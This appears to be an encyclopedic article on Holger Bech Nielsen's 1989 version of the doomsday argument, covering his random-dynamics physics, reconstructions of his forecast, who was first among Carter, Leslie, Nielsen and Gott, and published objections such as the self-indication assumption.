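# Holger Bech Nielsen's 1989 version of the doomsday argument

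## The doomsday argument and Nielsen's physics before 1989

Holger Bech Nielsen is a Danish theoretical physicist. In 1989 the journal *Acta Physica Polonica B* printed lectures of his that were mainly about why matter particles come in three families and why the forces between them have the strengths they have. In the lectures he also predicted that humanity would die out or shrink appreciably within a few hundred years. Later writers count this as a version of the doomsday argument, which most of the literature associates with Brandon Carter, John Leslie and J. Richard Gott.

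### The doomsday argument

According to the doomsday argument, our place in the order of human births makes a smaller total number of humans more probable than we had thought. This place, called the birth rank and written n, is roughly 60 billion for people alive at the start of the twenty-first century. The total, N, includes everyone who has lived or ever will live, and is unknown.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, illustrates the inference with two urns that look alike, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. That draw had one chance in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the probability that the chosen urn is the small one rises from 50% to 99.999%. This calculation is ordinary statistics. The doomsday argument applies it to the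 human race, treating humanity as the urn and your birth rank as the number on the ball.

To justify the comparison one needs the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers who actually exist. The set from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn is the reference class. If it consists of all humans, past and future, then

$$P(n \mid N) = \frac{1}{N} \quad \text{for } n \le N,$$

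and the probability is zero for any n above N. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, note that the argument needs only this: birth order has to be random, while the observer's other characteristics need not be. They concede that even this is unrealistic. Anyone reading their paper knows English, and so is rather unlikely to have been the first human. They accept the assumption all the same, partly because anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence as an observer) may be impossible without it.

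Bayes' theorem does the rest. Write P(N) for the prior probability of a total, the one you held before considering your birth rank, and P(N|n) for the posterior probability, the one you should hold afterwards. Then

$$P(N \mid n) = \frac{P(N)/N}{\sum_{M \ge n} P(M)/M} \quad \text{for } N \ge n.$$

Someone who learns only that at least 60 billion people have lived rules out every smaller total for the number of people who will ever live, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining totals in proportion. The doomsday argument also divides the probability of each total N by N, so larger totals lose probability relative to smaller ones.

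Bostrom's worked example allows just two totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion, with priors of 5% and 95%. A birth rank of 60 billion has a probability of one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, which is a thousand times less. So

$$P(200\text{ billion} \mid n) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/1000} \approx 0.98.$$

The odds have gone from 19 to 1 against the smaller total to about 53 to 1 in its favour. Any rank up to 200 billion would have given the same answer as 60 billion, because the calculation requires only that the rank be possible under both hypotheses.

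This shifts the probabilities but gives no date. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a probability of one in a million would end up at about one in a thousand, and could still expect a very long future. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses the same example and finds that the smaller total becomes nearly certain unless its prior probability was around one in a thousand or lower.

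When many totals are possible, the effect of the argument depends on the shape of the prior. Kopf, Krtouš and Page tried priors that fall off as $N^{-s}$, where N is the total, up to a very large maximum. If s is above 2, the expected total is already of the same order as the number of people born so far, and the argument generally reduces it only modestly. If s is below 1, the expected total stays far larger than that number even after the correction. The conclusion that the end is near depends on the doomsday argument only when s is between 1 and 2.

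Converting births into years requires a further assumption about population. If the total is 200 billion, about 140 billion births remain. If the population settles at 12 billion and people live for eighty years, figures Bostrom uses in a related calculation, 150 million people are born each year and the remaining births run out in a little over nine centuries. With a population a hundred times smaller, they would last more than 90,000 years.

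Hardly anyone disputes the doomsday argument's arithmetic, but people disagree about whether a person's position in history is enough like a ball drawn at random from an urn, and about which prior to use in the formula. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, completely cancels the argument's shift in probability toward earlier extinction.

### Nielsen and random dynamics

Nielsen began studying physics at the University of Copenhagen in 1961 and spent his career at its Niels Bohr Institute, where he is now professor emeritus. He was one of the founders of string theory. Independently of Yoichiro Nambu and Leonard Susskind, he proposed that the Veneziano model, a formula then used for collisions between strongly interacting particles, described vibrating strings. He and Masao Ninomiya also proved the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem, which states that, under broad conditions, a particle with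 a definite handedness cannot be put on a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous space, without a mirror-image partner. Danes know him as an enthusiastic public lecturer.

Random dynamics is Nielsen's long-running project of treating the fundamental laws of nature as so complicated that they may be taken as random, and deriving the known laws from that. In *Random Dynamics, Three Generations, and Skewness* (1992), he cites two earlier works for the project, the older from a 1976 summer school. Particle physicists mostly expect nature to become simpler and more symmetrical as they probe it at higher energies. Nielsen instead assumes an irreducibly complex bottom layer at or above the Planck scale, as Kleppe (2004) describes in *Randomness in Random Dynamics*. The Planck scale is the energy at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong, roughly fifteen powers of ten beyond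 the reach of any accelerator.

Kleppe explains that order emerges because the complexity "is shaved away" at lower energies. The only features that survive are those that practically every complicated model shares when viewed over long distances. Similarly, a short enough piece of any smooth curve looks like a straight line, however much the curve wriggles, and its height and slope are enough to describe it. Experiments are confined to a very short piece of the curve. Quite different random models would therefore lead to the same kind of measured law, so it would not matter which model was true of nature.

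Nielsen and Rugh work this out for the Weyl equation in a later paper, *Why Do We Live in 3+1 Dimensions?* The equation governs a massless particle of one handedness, whose wave has two components in our four-dimensional spacetime. An operation that turns one two-component wave into another is a two-by-two matrix. There are four independent matrices of that size, and the Weyl equation uses all of them, one for each dimension of spacetime. Any smooth linear law for such a wave takes the form of the Weyl equation when only the terms that matter at low momentum are kept, so relativity emerges without being assumed. The remaining freedom in the coefficients behaves like an electromagnetic and a gravitational field. Apart from a trivial one-dimensional case, the number of independent matrices equals the number of spacetime dimensions only in four dimensions.

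For this result, Nielsen and Rugh explicitly assume that the law is linear, that it has no term independent of the wave, and that the number of components stays at two. Real particles can have more components, because quarks also carry colour, the charge of the strong force. Nielsen and Rugh treat this as a serious threat to the whole approach.

Nielsen makes the general point another way in *Imaginary part of action, Future functioning as hidden variables* (2009). If a computer reads a long random tape and prints an output enormously longer than the tape, the output cannot contain more randomness than the tape did, so most of it must be repetition and pattern. His slogan for the project is that almost all theories would predict the right effective laws.

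According to Tarzi (2014), in *Multicoloured Random Graphs*, the things to derive included all the symmetries of physics. Among them were Lorentz invariance, which means that the laws are the same for all steadily moving observers, and gauge invariance, the symmetry from which the theory of the forces follows. In 1987, Don Bennett, Niels Brene and Nielsen wrote of deriving the known laws "from an almost empty set of assumptions", in a passage reproduced in *Raumzeitkonzeptionen in der Quantengravitation (Spacetime in Quantum Gravity)* (2011). The work continues in *Could random dynamics derive quantum mechanics via the weak value?* (2025), where Nielsen and Nagao sketch a route to quantum mechanics itself, which they admit looks wild.

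A programme like this is hard to test because, if nearly every starting point leads to the known laws, agreement with those laws doesn't favour one starting point over another. The programme needed numerical predictions that could turn out wrong, and Bennett, Nielsen and Ivica Picek published some in 1988.

### The 1988 relations

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, describes three forces other than gravity. Physicists label them by their symmetry groups: SU(3) for the strong force, SU(2) for the weak force, and U(1) for a third force that mixes with the weak one to give electromagnetism. A fine structure constant sets the strength of each. The most familiar such constant, for electromagnetism, is about 1/137. The theory also has three fermion generations, families of matter particles that are alike except in mass. The electron belongs to the first, and the muon and the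 tau are its heavier copies in the second and third. The Standard Model doesn't explain why there are three generations or why the constants have the values they do. Bennett, Nielsen and Picek related the number of generations to the values of the constants, and these relations were the main subject of the 1989 lectures.

Picek (1992) explains the reasoning in *Critical Couplings and Three Generations in a Random-Dynamics Inspired Model*. Near the Planck scale, space is a lattice with symmetry groups scattered over it at random. Most of these groups leave no trace at longer distances, but several copies of the Standard Model's group survive, one for each generation. At still longer distances, it becomes impossible to keep track of which copy is which, an effect the three physicists call "confusion". Only waves in which all the copies vibrate the same way survive, and these are the photons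 and other force carriers that we observe.

Such a shared wave couples more weakly than the wave of any single copy. If there are G generations and every copy has the same strength $\alpha_{\text{copy}}$, then the observed strength is

$$\alpha_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{copy}}}{G}.$$

On this account, the forces are weak because there are many generations. To get numbers from the formula, Bennett, Nielsen and Picek needed a value for $\alpha_{\text{copy}}$, so they used a critical coupling. Above this strength, a force confines its own field, as the strong force does inside a proton, and none of the field reaches longer distances. Since we do see these forces, each copy's coupling must be below that limit. They went further and assumed that each copy's coupling is right at the limit, although seeing the forces supports only the upper bound.

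One can then take the measured constants, use the standard equations to calculate their values at the Planck scale, and solve for G. Peccei, a physicist outside the group, gives the answers in his survey *The Mystery of Flavor* as 3.4 from U(1), 3.5 from SU(2) and 3.1 from SU(3). He found this remarkable for such a simple framework, and judged some of the assumptions questionable but not unreasonable. He also saw no way to develop the scheme further, since it did not indicate how the weak force's symmetry breaks or how quarks and leptons get their masses.

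In the simplest version of the calculation, Picek's own figures put the upper limits on G at 3.29 from the strong force, 3.96 from the weak force and 2.84 from U(1). The last of these would exclude the three generations we know to exist. The refined version has one more adjustable quantity, the share of the lattice on which an additional term in the equations is active. Each force then gives a line on a graph of G against a quantity built from that share, and the three lines cross at a single point, where G equals 3. Two lines will nearly always cross, so the evidence is that the third passes through the same point and that G is a whole number there. This is suggestive, but it is limited support for a randomly structured lattice at the Planck scale, and the critical couplings themselves come from a rough approximation.

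Nielsen had presented the link between generations and couplings at a symposium in October 1986. In the 1992 text, he stresses that he predicted only three generations before experiments at LEP, the electron–positron collider at CERN, confirmed it. Physicists already knew of particles from three generations when he made the prediction, so the risky part was that no fourth would be found.

The strength of U(1) remained hard to predict. Bennett, Froggatt and Nielsen (1997), in *Standard Model Couplings with $α^{-1}=137 \pm 9$ from Multiple Point Criticality*, obtained the familiar 137 for the inverse of the electromagnetic constant, with an uncertainty of nearly 7%. Nielsen (2024), in *Approximate SU(5), Fine Structure Constants*, concedes that the older work predicted the U(1) strength less well than the other two and needed extra assumptions to do so. His newer model replaces those assumptions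 with an approximate version of SU(5), a larger symmetry that contains all three groups. The number of generations still enters the formulas directly. At one particular energy, the inverse weak and strong constants should differ by three times π/2, or 4.71, and the measured values give 4.62.

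## What Nielsen predicted in 1989, and how the reasoning works

Nielsen's paper, whose title begins *Random Dynamics and Relations*, appeared in *Acta Physica Polonica B* (volume 20, pages 427–468). In the last sentence of the abstract, he predicts that within a few hundred years humanity will either die out or "decrease appreciably in population". He describes this subject as "in a sense not even physics", though inspired by random dynamics.

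The abstract doesn't give a cause or a probability for the decline, say what counts as an appreciable decrease, or mention birth ranks. We know from later writers, chiefly John Leslie in *Anthropic Prediction* (1994), that the passage is a doomsday argument. Leslie locates it on pages 454 to 459, six of the paper's 42 pages, and treats it as the argument he had taken up from Carter. On this argument, it would be surprising to find yourself in the first thousandth of all the people who will ever live, and this is a reason to doubt that humanity will keep up its present numbers for many more centuries.

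Leslie also writes that Nielsen may have overlooked that the argument can only shift an existing estimate of humanity's prospects. He compares the case with a calculation by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who argued from the number of improbable steps in human evolution that the biosphere probably has at most 41,000 years left. Barrow and Tipler discussed computer simulations of the climate only after this calculation, but Leslie thinks such evidence should have gone in at the start, as the prior. If Leslie is right about Nielsen, Nielsen went directly from our position in history to a forecast in years.

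### A reconstruction of the calculation

Nielsen's abstract gives the conclusion without the calculation. The reconstruction below uses the standard form of the argument, and he may have reached his figure differently.

The simplest form of the argument uses no prior. Imagine that every human who ever lives claims that at least half of all human births have already happened. Only those born in the second half of the order are right, so half of them are right, however large the total is. If they all claim instead that at least a twentieth of births have happened, 95% of them are right. Someone who regards themselves as a typical human can use the share of people who are right as the chance that their own claim is true. With n births so far, the total would then have a 50% chance of being below 2n and a 95% chance of being below 20n.

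Strictly speaking, this tells us how likely various birth ranks are for a given total, whereas a forecast needs the probability of various totals for a given birth rank. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' theorem and a prior. The prior that reproduces these figures makes P(N) proportional to 1/N, which is the case s = 1 among the priors that Kopf and colleagues tried. It gives equal probability to every tenfold range, so that a total between 100 billion and a trillion is as likely as one between 1 trillion and 10 trillion. In that sense it suits someone who has no idea even of the order of magnitude. The self-sampling assumption contributes another factor of 1/N. For large numbers, integrals can replace the sums, and

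$$P(N > kn \mid n) \approx \frac{\int_{kn}^{\infty} dN/N^2}{\int_{n}^{\infty} dN/N^2} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Setting k to 2 gives the median, at which as many births lie ahead as behind. The average total is infinite, so it is no use here. If one imposes a maximum total, as Kopf and colleagues do, the average becomes finite but depends on the maximum. With a maximum of a thousand times the number of people born so far, the average is about seven times that number.

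With 60 billion past births and 130 million births a year, the median future is about 460 years. A higher estimate of past births, 117 billion, makes it 900 years. Estimates from around the time of Nielsen's paper varied even more. Kopf and colleagues wrote that 5–10% of all humans so far were alive then. Leslie put the figure at roughly 10%, but allowed for up to about 30% in a 1990 article that Bostrom quotes in *The Doomsday Argument*. About 5.2 billion people were alive in 1989. If they were 5% of all humans so far, the median future at 130 million births a year is 800 years; at 10% it is 400 years, and at 30% only about 130. Most of these estimates would have given Nielsen "a few hundred years".

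One can also work out the chance that human births end within a given time. If b people are born each year, the chance that the last birth comes within t years is

$$P(\text{end within } t) = \frac{bt}{n + bt}.$$

With 60 billion past births and 130 million more each year, the risk is about 18% over the next century, 39% over three centuries and 68% over a thousand years. The risk in the coming year is about 0.2%, and this annual risk declines slowly as more people are born.

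A forecast with 95% confidence has to allow for 19 times as many future births as past ones. If the number of births per year stays constant, that many births would take about 8,800 years using the lower count of past births and 17,000 using the higher. The second figure matches the one in Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*. Under the same assumption, Nielsen's few hundred years is a middle estimate, with roughly even odds of being too short, and is far below the 95% limit.

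Population growth changes this considerably. In 1989 the world's population was growing by about 1.7% a year. Had births continued to increase at that rate from 130 million a year, the next 60 billion would have taken about 130 years, and 19 times 60 billion only about 300. Kopf and colleagues summarise the argument this way, saying that if humans continued "at present or growing populations" for more than a few hundred years, it would be unlikely for us to be among the small fraction alive by now. Nielsen could therefore have meant, with high confidence, that such growth cannot last. A claim like that is easy to believe without a doomsday argument, since 300 years of such growth would have produced a population of nearly 800 billion. The wording of the abstract fits both this reading and the middle estimate.

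### Why a smaller population would do

Nielsen predicted either extinction or an appreciable fall in population. The second outcome is possible because the argument concerns how many people are still to be born and does not directly limit how long those births take. At 1 million births a year, 60 billion births would take 60,000 years. If people lived for eighty years, the population would be 80 million, about 1% of today's. People born today would still be near the middle of the order of births, although nearly all of the species' remaining time would come after the population had shrunk.

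The fall has to be large and lasting. Halving annual births only extends 460 years to 920, and a population that crashed and then recovered would soon be adding 130 million births a year again. Leslie states the alternative more strictly than Nielsen, writing that the race might "shrink to a tiny size and remain there".

Bostrom points out a third possibility that Nielsen's sentence omits. Much longer individual lives would, like a drastic fall in population, be compatible with humanity surviving for millions of years. Eight billion people who each lived for a thousand years would need only 8 million births a year to keep up their numbers, so 60 billion births would last 7,500 years without extinction or a fall in population. Nielsen's two outcomes are the only ones if lifespans stay roughly as they are, which was a natural assumption in 1989.

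Whether longer lives extend the forecast depends on whether one counts people or observations. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, first counts people and estimates roughly 700 years, based on about 100 billion future births at 150 million a year. It then considers treating yourself as a random observation instead of a random person. Many of the people born before us died very young and so made few observations, which makes the past smaller relative to the present. A forecast based on observations should therefore be shorter than one based on births. Longer lives would not extend it, since eight billion people make about as many observations in a year whether they live for eighty years or a thousand.

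### The connection with random dynamics

Nielsen claims only that random dynamics inspired the prediction, and the abstract does not explain how. The most likely connection is that random dynamics and the doomsday argument both treat what we observe as typical of a random draw. In random dynamics, the fundamental law is in effect a random draw from an enormous range of complicated laws, and Nielsen hopes to derive the known laws from almost any of them. In the doomsday argument, each of us is a random draw from the human race. In both cases, a hypothesis becomes less credible if our observations would be a rare exception under it.

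Physicists were already using this kind of reasoning on other problems. Leslie introduces the doomsday argument through Steven Weinberg's work on the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space. If a theory makes one observable value far more likely than another, and we observe the unlikely one, we have some reason to think the theory was wrong about the odds. The argument Leslie attributes to Carter and Nielsen is close to this, with a birth rank in place of the constant's value and a forecast of humanity's future in place of the theory.

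However, random dynamics succeeds if it hardly matters which law was drawn, while the doomsday argument depends on the draw making a difference. A rank of 60 billion is evidence about the total only because a much larger total would have made much higher ranks likely. If our rank were certain to be the same whatever the total, we would learn nothing about the total from it.

Accepting random dynamics doesn't commit anyone to the doomsday argument, or vice versa. A physicist can believe that the fundamental laws are random and still refuse to treat themselves as a randomly chosen human, and Carter and Leslie argued for the doomsday conclusion without using random dynamics. Evidence against one also need not count against the other. A fourth generation of light matter particles would have undermined the relations Nielsen published in 1988 without affecting the forecast about humanity, and a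 flourishing population in the year 3000 would not be evidence against random dynamics.

### Nielsen's version beside Gott's and Leslie's

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes two main versions of the doomsday argument. Gott's version predicts how long something will last from how long it has already lasted, while Leslie's shifts the probabilities of competing theories about the future.

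Gott assumes that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that lifetime, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott takes the human species to be 200,000 years old and, as Olum reports, concludes with 95% probability that it will last at least 5,100 more years and at most 7.8 million more years.

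Nielsen's few hundred years cannot have come from this calculation. With a past of 200,000 years, the median forecast is another 200,000 years, and the chance of the end coming within three centuries is about 0.15%. A forecast as short as his requires counting people, or something else that has grown about as fast as the population. Few people were alive during most of those 200,000 years, so those years make up a much larger share of the species' age than of its births.

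Gott's method also works with counts of people. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* credits Gott with a 1994 variant that uses one's rank in a sequence, and describes its predictions as equivalent. The two versions give the same ratios of future to past, but their predictions in years can be very far apart. Bostrom applies the method to 60 billion births and gets a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births, or about 12 to 18,000 years at 130 million births a year. He also gives humanity a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years if the population settles at 12 billion. This matches the reconstructed formula with k equal to 4, which means three times as many future births as past ones, or 180 billion, and these would take 1,200 years at 150 million a year. The formula also fits Gott's estimate that humanity has about a one in a billion chance of colonising the galaxy, since he expected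 colonisation to mean at least a billion times more people in the future than in the past.

Leslie's version needs a prior probability to produce a forecast. In one of his examples, the human race either ends by 2100 or lasts for many more centuries. A human has a 10% chance of living in the 1990s if the race ends by 2100 and a 0.1% chance otherwise. Finding oneself in the 1990s therefore raises a 1% prior probability of the early end to just over 50%.

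In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) says he was first inclined to put the risk of doom within five centuries at about 5%, but changed this to 40% after considering the dangers in light of the doomsday argument. That multiplies the odds by about 13, compared with 100 in the example above. The reconstructed formula, with 60 billion past births and 130 million a year, gives 52% for the same five centuries. The two results are fairly close, but Leslie's would change if he learned that a nuclear war was more or less likely than he had thought, while the formula has no term for such information.

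Bostrom shows why this matters with an example about Stonehenge, which Gott had used to illustrate his method. If you belong to a group that plans to blow up the monument tonight, and the explosives are already in the truck, its age is a poor guide to how much longer it will stand.

On this point Nielsen seems closer to Gott. Olum also groups the two together, writing that they gave the argument "in somewhat different form" from Carter and Leslie. Nielsen forecasts a period of years, and Leslie complains that Nielsen may have left out the prior. Kopf and colleagues similarly complain that Gott never mentions a prior for the total in his original paper. Gott later explained that he was adopting a specific vague prior, which Kopf and colleagues equate with the 1/N rule. If Nielsen reached his few hundred years in the same way, he also needed such a prior, whether or not he stated it.

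## Who reached the argument first, and how later writers credit Nielsen

Carter thought of the doomsday argument first, in about 1982, but did not publish it. Leslie and Nielsen both published it in 1989, possibly in the same month, and Gott's article followed in *Nature* on 27 May 1993. It is harder to establish whether Nielsen worked the argument out himself. Olum says that he did, as do Kopf and colleagues, but they don't give their reasons. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom suggests that the physicist Frank Tipler may have influenced Nielsen.

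### Carter's unpublished argument

Brandon Carter, an astrophysicist at the Paris Observatory, introduced the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. In *Doomsday Revisited*, a short paper for his eightieth birthday meeting, Carter (2022) recalls first putting the argument forward forty years earlier, which would be 1982, at a meeting Martin Rees had organised in Cambridge. Other writers give about the same date. Bostrom (1996), for example, writes in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* that Carter conceived it "some fifteen years ago", which would be about 1981.

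Carter also explains why he held it back. At Cambridge he had assumed that the human population had always grown exponentially, doubling about every 35 years. With growth like that, about as many people are alive at any moment as lived before them. If we are typical, roughly as many people should come after us as came before, so growth would have to stop within a few generations. Before he could publish this, he learned from United Nations estimates that the doubling time had been getting shorter, while the number of people involved in each doubling had stayed roughly constant at about ten billion. There have been about ten doublings since *Homo sapiens* appeared, so about 100 billion people have lived.

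On the corrected count, Carter expects roughly another 100 billion births, which would take about 770 years at 130 million a year. Nielsen's "few hundred years" is much closer to this than to the few generations of the Cambridge version. Carter finds the new figure mildly reassuring about the risk of a world war in our lifetimes, because such a war would leave far fewer future births than he expects.

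Writers who want a printed source for Carter usually cite Carter (1983), *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, published by the Royal Society. Olum cites it for the doomsday argument itself, and Kopf and colleagues cite it beside a reference to Carter's "largely unpublished lectures". The paper is about how long intelligent life takes to evolve, and it doesn't contain the doomsday argument. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun can keep conditions favourable for about 10 billion in all. Biology and the physics of stars have no obvious reason to produce such similar numbers. Carter proposes that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it evolves in time only on rare planets, and usually late even there. Observers can find themselves only on those planets.

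He then estimates how many very improbable steps evolution required. If there were n of them, the time left after the last one should be about 1/n of the whole period the star allows. The Sun is roughly halfway through its life, so Carter concludes that there were probably only one or two such steps. He does not count human beings or use anyone's birth rank in this calculation. He considers that the Earth's climate might have been about to turn unfavourable anyway, which would leave room for more steps, but he means a natural change on a geological timescale.

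Carter comes closest to the doomsday argument in the printed discussion that follows the paper. The astronomer William McCrea asked about the role a catastrophe seemed to play in the theory. Carter replied that he preferred to call the natural limits a "cut-off". He said the word "catastrophe" would better suit a man-made ecological disaster, which "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle" but had nothing directly to do with his talk. Only a reader who already knew the doomsday argument could recognise it behind this remark.

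Carter published no full statement of the argument at the time, so the familiar version may not be the one he had in mind. Leslie said he was working "only from rumours about how Carter was running it", as quoted in McCutcheon's *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* (2018). McCutcheon uses the method of Carter's 1983 paper to reconstruct what Carter would have argued, and arrives at a milder argument than Leslie's comparison with urns.

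Suppose again that humanity's total is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, this time with equal prior probabilities. The urn version raises the smaller total to 1000/1001, or 99.9%. McCutcheon instead compares theories about x, the share of all human-like species that stop at the smaller total. Every species has 200 billion members with ranks up to 200 billion, whether it ends early or late. If a share x of species end early, the fraction of all individuals who have such a low rank is therefore

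$$\frac{200\text{ billion}}{200\text{ billion}\cdot x + 200\text{ trillion}\cdot(1-x)} = \frac{1}{1000-999x}.$$

A low birth rank is evidence for theories with a high x. How much this changes the forecast for our own species depends on how uncertain we were about x. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability of the smaller total rises from 50% to about 86%. It rises to only 66% if the prior is concentrated towards the middle, and to 97% if it is concentrated towards the extremes. We get the urn result only if we were sure that either all such species end early or none do. If we knew that exactly half of them did, our birth rank would not change the forecast.

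McCutcheon's account is also a reconstruction, and Carter's 2022 account is too brief to confirm it. If it is right, anyone who says Nielsen found Carter's argument is comparing Nielsen's argument with Leslie's.

### Two publications in 1989

The philosopher John Leslie published *Risking the World's End* in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in May 1989. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography of work on the far future of the universe, Ćirković (2003) calls Leslie's paper the "very first exposition" of the argument in print. Bostrom is more careful in *The Doomsday Argument*, crediting Leslie with being the first to state the argument clearly in print.

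The care is justified because Nielsen's lectures are in the fifth issue of *Acta Physica Polonica B* for the same year, which for a monthly journal would normally be the May issue. Journals often come out late, so a cover date can't settle a difference of a few weeks. Leslie's stronger claim to credit is that he gave the argument its own article. Nielsen's discussion comes near the end of a long paper on particle physics, and only the last sentence of the abstract would have given a reader reason to look for it there.

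Nielsen probably made the prediction aloud before either text appeared, since his abstract refers to "my talks". The journal's next issue contains a paper given at the Cracow School of Theoretical Physics, held in Zakopane from 31 May to 10 June 1988, and Nielsen's lectures may come from the same school. If they do, he publicly forecast the decline of humanity about a year before Leslie's article, but still some six years after Carter spoke in Cambridge.

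In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom dates Nielsen's work to 1981. That date would make it eight years older than Leslie's article and probably older than Carter's talk, but Bostrom says in the same paragraph that Carter was first. Kopf and colleagues, Olum, McCutcheon and Leslie all cite the 1989 paper, and Leslie gives the page numbers.

The most likely explanation is a wrong digit. Small errors are common in these references. Kopf and colleagues give the wrong volume of *Nature* for Gott's article and spell Nielsen's first name "Holgar", while McCutcheon calls him "Nielson". Bostrom may instead have meant another paper on random dynamics, a project Nielsen had started by 1976, that contains an early hint of the prediction. Unless someone finds such a passage, 1989 is the earliest date with good evidence.

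### Did Nielsen hear of it from Tipler?

Frank Tipler helped to spread Carter's idea. According to Bostrom, Leslie worked from rumours he had heard from Tipler. Leslie also told Kopf and colleagues that Tipler had named the argument. Carter objected to the name in 1994 and still calls it melodramatic in his 2022 account. Tipler was following Carter's work closely, and the 1983 paper lists a forthcoming work by Tipler and John Barrow among general discussions of the anthropic principle.

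So Tipler knew the argument before May 1989 and had told at least one person about it. Bostrom writes only that Nielsen "might have been influenced by Tipler", and mentions no meeting or letter between the two men.

Nielsen's abstract is weak evidence that he reached the argument independently. He cites three earlier papers for the physics, naming his collaborators each time, but cites nobody for the prediction about humanity, which he describes as inspired by random dynamics. The evidence is weak because physicists seldom use an abstract to acknowledge a conversation. No other statement by Nielsen about where the idea came from has turned up, and he doesn't seem to have claimed priority over Carter or Leslie.

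Several other people appear to have found the argument on their own. Besides Gott, *The Doomsday Argument* names the physicist Stephen Barr and Saar Wilf, who convinced Bostrom that he had discovered it independently. Since people kept rediscovering the argument, Nielsen could have found it too, particularly as he was already asking what a random law of nature would look like.

On the other hand, Carter describes his original suggestion as "unpublished but widely circulated", so Nielsen could have heard it from many physicists, whether or not Tipler was involved. Leslie built a detailed version from rumours, and most physicists could do the calculation themselves after hearing a single sentence about our being improbably early humans. Someone who starts from a half-remembered remark may honestly regard the result as his own.

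Nielsen and Carter both predict either extinction or a smaller population. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2006), Carter expects either a catastrophe or a gradual decline, which would have to start sooner but could last much longer. In 2022 he again writes that humanity can avoid a sudden end only if its numbers gradually fall. This similarity doesn't show whether one borrowed from the other, because the two alternatives follow from the argument itself, and people working separately would both arrive at them.

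It therefore seems plausible that Nielsen discovered the argument independently, but nobody has shown that he did. The case for Gott is stronger, because Kopf and colleagues, Olum and Bostrom all call his discovery independent, and none of them suggests how he might have heard of Carter's argument.

### How later writers credit him

Leslie discussed Nielsen's pages in 1994. That same year, Kopf and colleagues wrote that Nielsen and Gott had each discovered variants of the argument independently, and referred to the "Carter-Leslie-Nielsen-Gott doomsday argument". This is the most generous credit Nielsen has received. They probably didn't base it on anything he told them. They thank Carter, Leslie and Gott for lengthy responses to their first draft, and say that long discussions with Leslie prompted the paper, but don't mention hearing from Nielsen.

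Two years later, Bostrom named only Carter, Gott and Leslie when he introduced the argument. By 2002 he had added Nielsen, both as an apparent discoverer and, in a note, as one of its "distinguished supporters", along with Carter, Gott, Tipler and several other physicists. His source for the list of supporters is a personal communication from Leslie, so at least part of Nielsen's standing in this literature comes from one well-informed reader. The list is not separate evidence that Nielsen supported the argument, but there is no reason to doubt that he did, since he states its conclusion outright in his abstract.

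Olum names all four men in the abstract of his 2000 paper. In the text, he credits Carter and Leslie with introducing the argument and says that Gott, "and also" Nielsen, reached it independently. This wording makes Nielsen seem secondary to Gott, whose article appeared four years after his. Olum goes on to set out the Carter–Leslie form and Gott's form in detail, but he does not explain how Nielsen's differed.

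Ćirković leaves Nielsen out of the doomsday section of his bibliography, where he traces the argument's history from Carter through Leslie to Gott. He lists 25 works on the argument, including papers by Kopf and colleagues and by Olum that both mention Nielsen in their abstracts. He may have left out Nielsen's paper because it is about fermion generations and discusses the argument only in six pages near the end. Carter doesn't mention Nielsen in 2022 either, but he also omits Gott, and he names Leslie mainly to complain about the word "doomsday". McCutcheon names Nielsen in a bracket beside Gott, as someone else to consult on the argument.

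None of these later writers describes what Nielsen wrote, so the reader has to rely on Leslie's few sentences or the 1989 paper itself.

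## How papers that name Nielsen answer the argument

Three of the physics papers that name Nielsen as an author of the argument also raise objections to it. Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page wrote theirs in 1994, Ken Olum in 2000, and Olum again in 2013 with Austin Gerig and Alexander Vilenkin. Their objections apply to Nielsen's version only because it makes the same inference as the other versions, from an early place in the order of births to a smaller total number of births.

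### Two kinds of prior

Kopf and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the prior probability of N". The first, P₀(N), is the probability that a human history has N people in all, whoever they are. The second, P(N), is the probability that a history containing you has N people. The doomsday argument starts from P(N), but they think P₀(N) is more basic and would be easier to calculate if anyone had a theory of human histories.

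To get from P₀(N) to P(N), they assume that if two histories are equally probable, you are equally likely to be any of the people in either. A history with a thousand times as many people is then a thousand times more likely to include you:

$$P(N) = \frac{N\,P_0(N)}{\sum_{M} M\,P_0(M)}.$$

This is the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existing at all favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The chance of having your particular birth rank is still 1/N, so the two factors cancel exactly:

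$$P(N \mid n) \propto \frac{1}{N}\,P(N) \propto P_0(N) \quad \text{for } N \ge n.$$

Your birth rank rules out totals below n and does nothing else.

In the earlier example, with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, suppose P₀ is 5% for the smaller total and 95% for the larger. Your existence raises the odds in favor of the larger total from 19:1 to 19,000:1, so the probability of the smaller total falls to about 0.005%. A rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is small, so learning your rank brings the odds back to 19:1. The smaller total ends with a probability of 5%, compared with 98% in the doomsday argument.

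Kopf and colleagues compare this to two roads, one with many more houses than the other. A house picked at random from all the houses is probably on the road with more houses. But if it turns out to be the third house from the north end, the two roads are equally likely, because each has exactly one house in that position.

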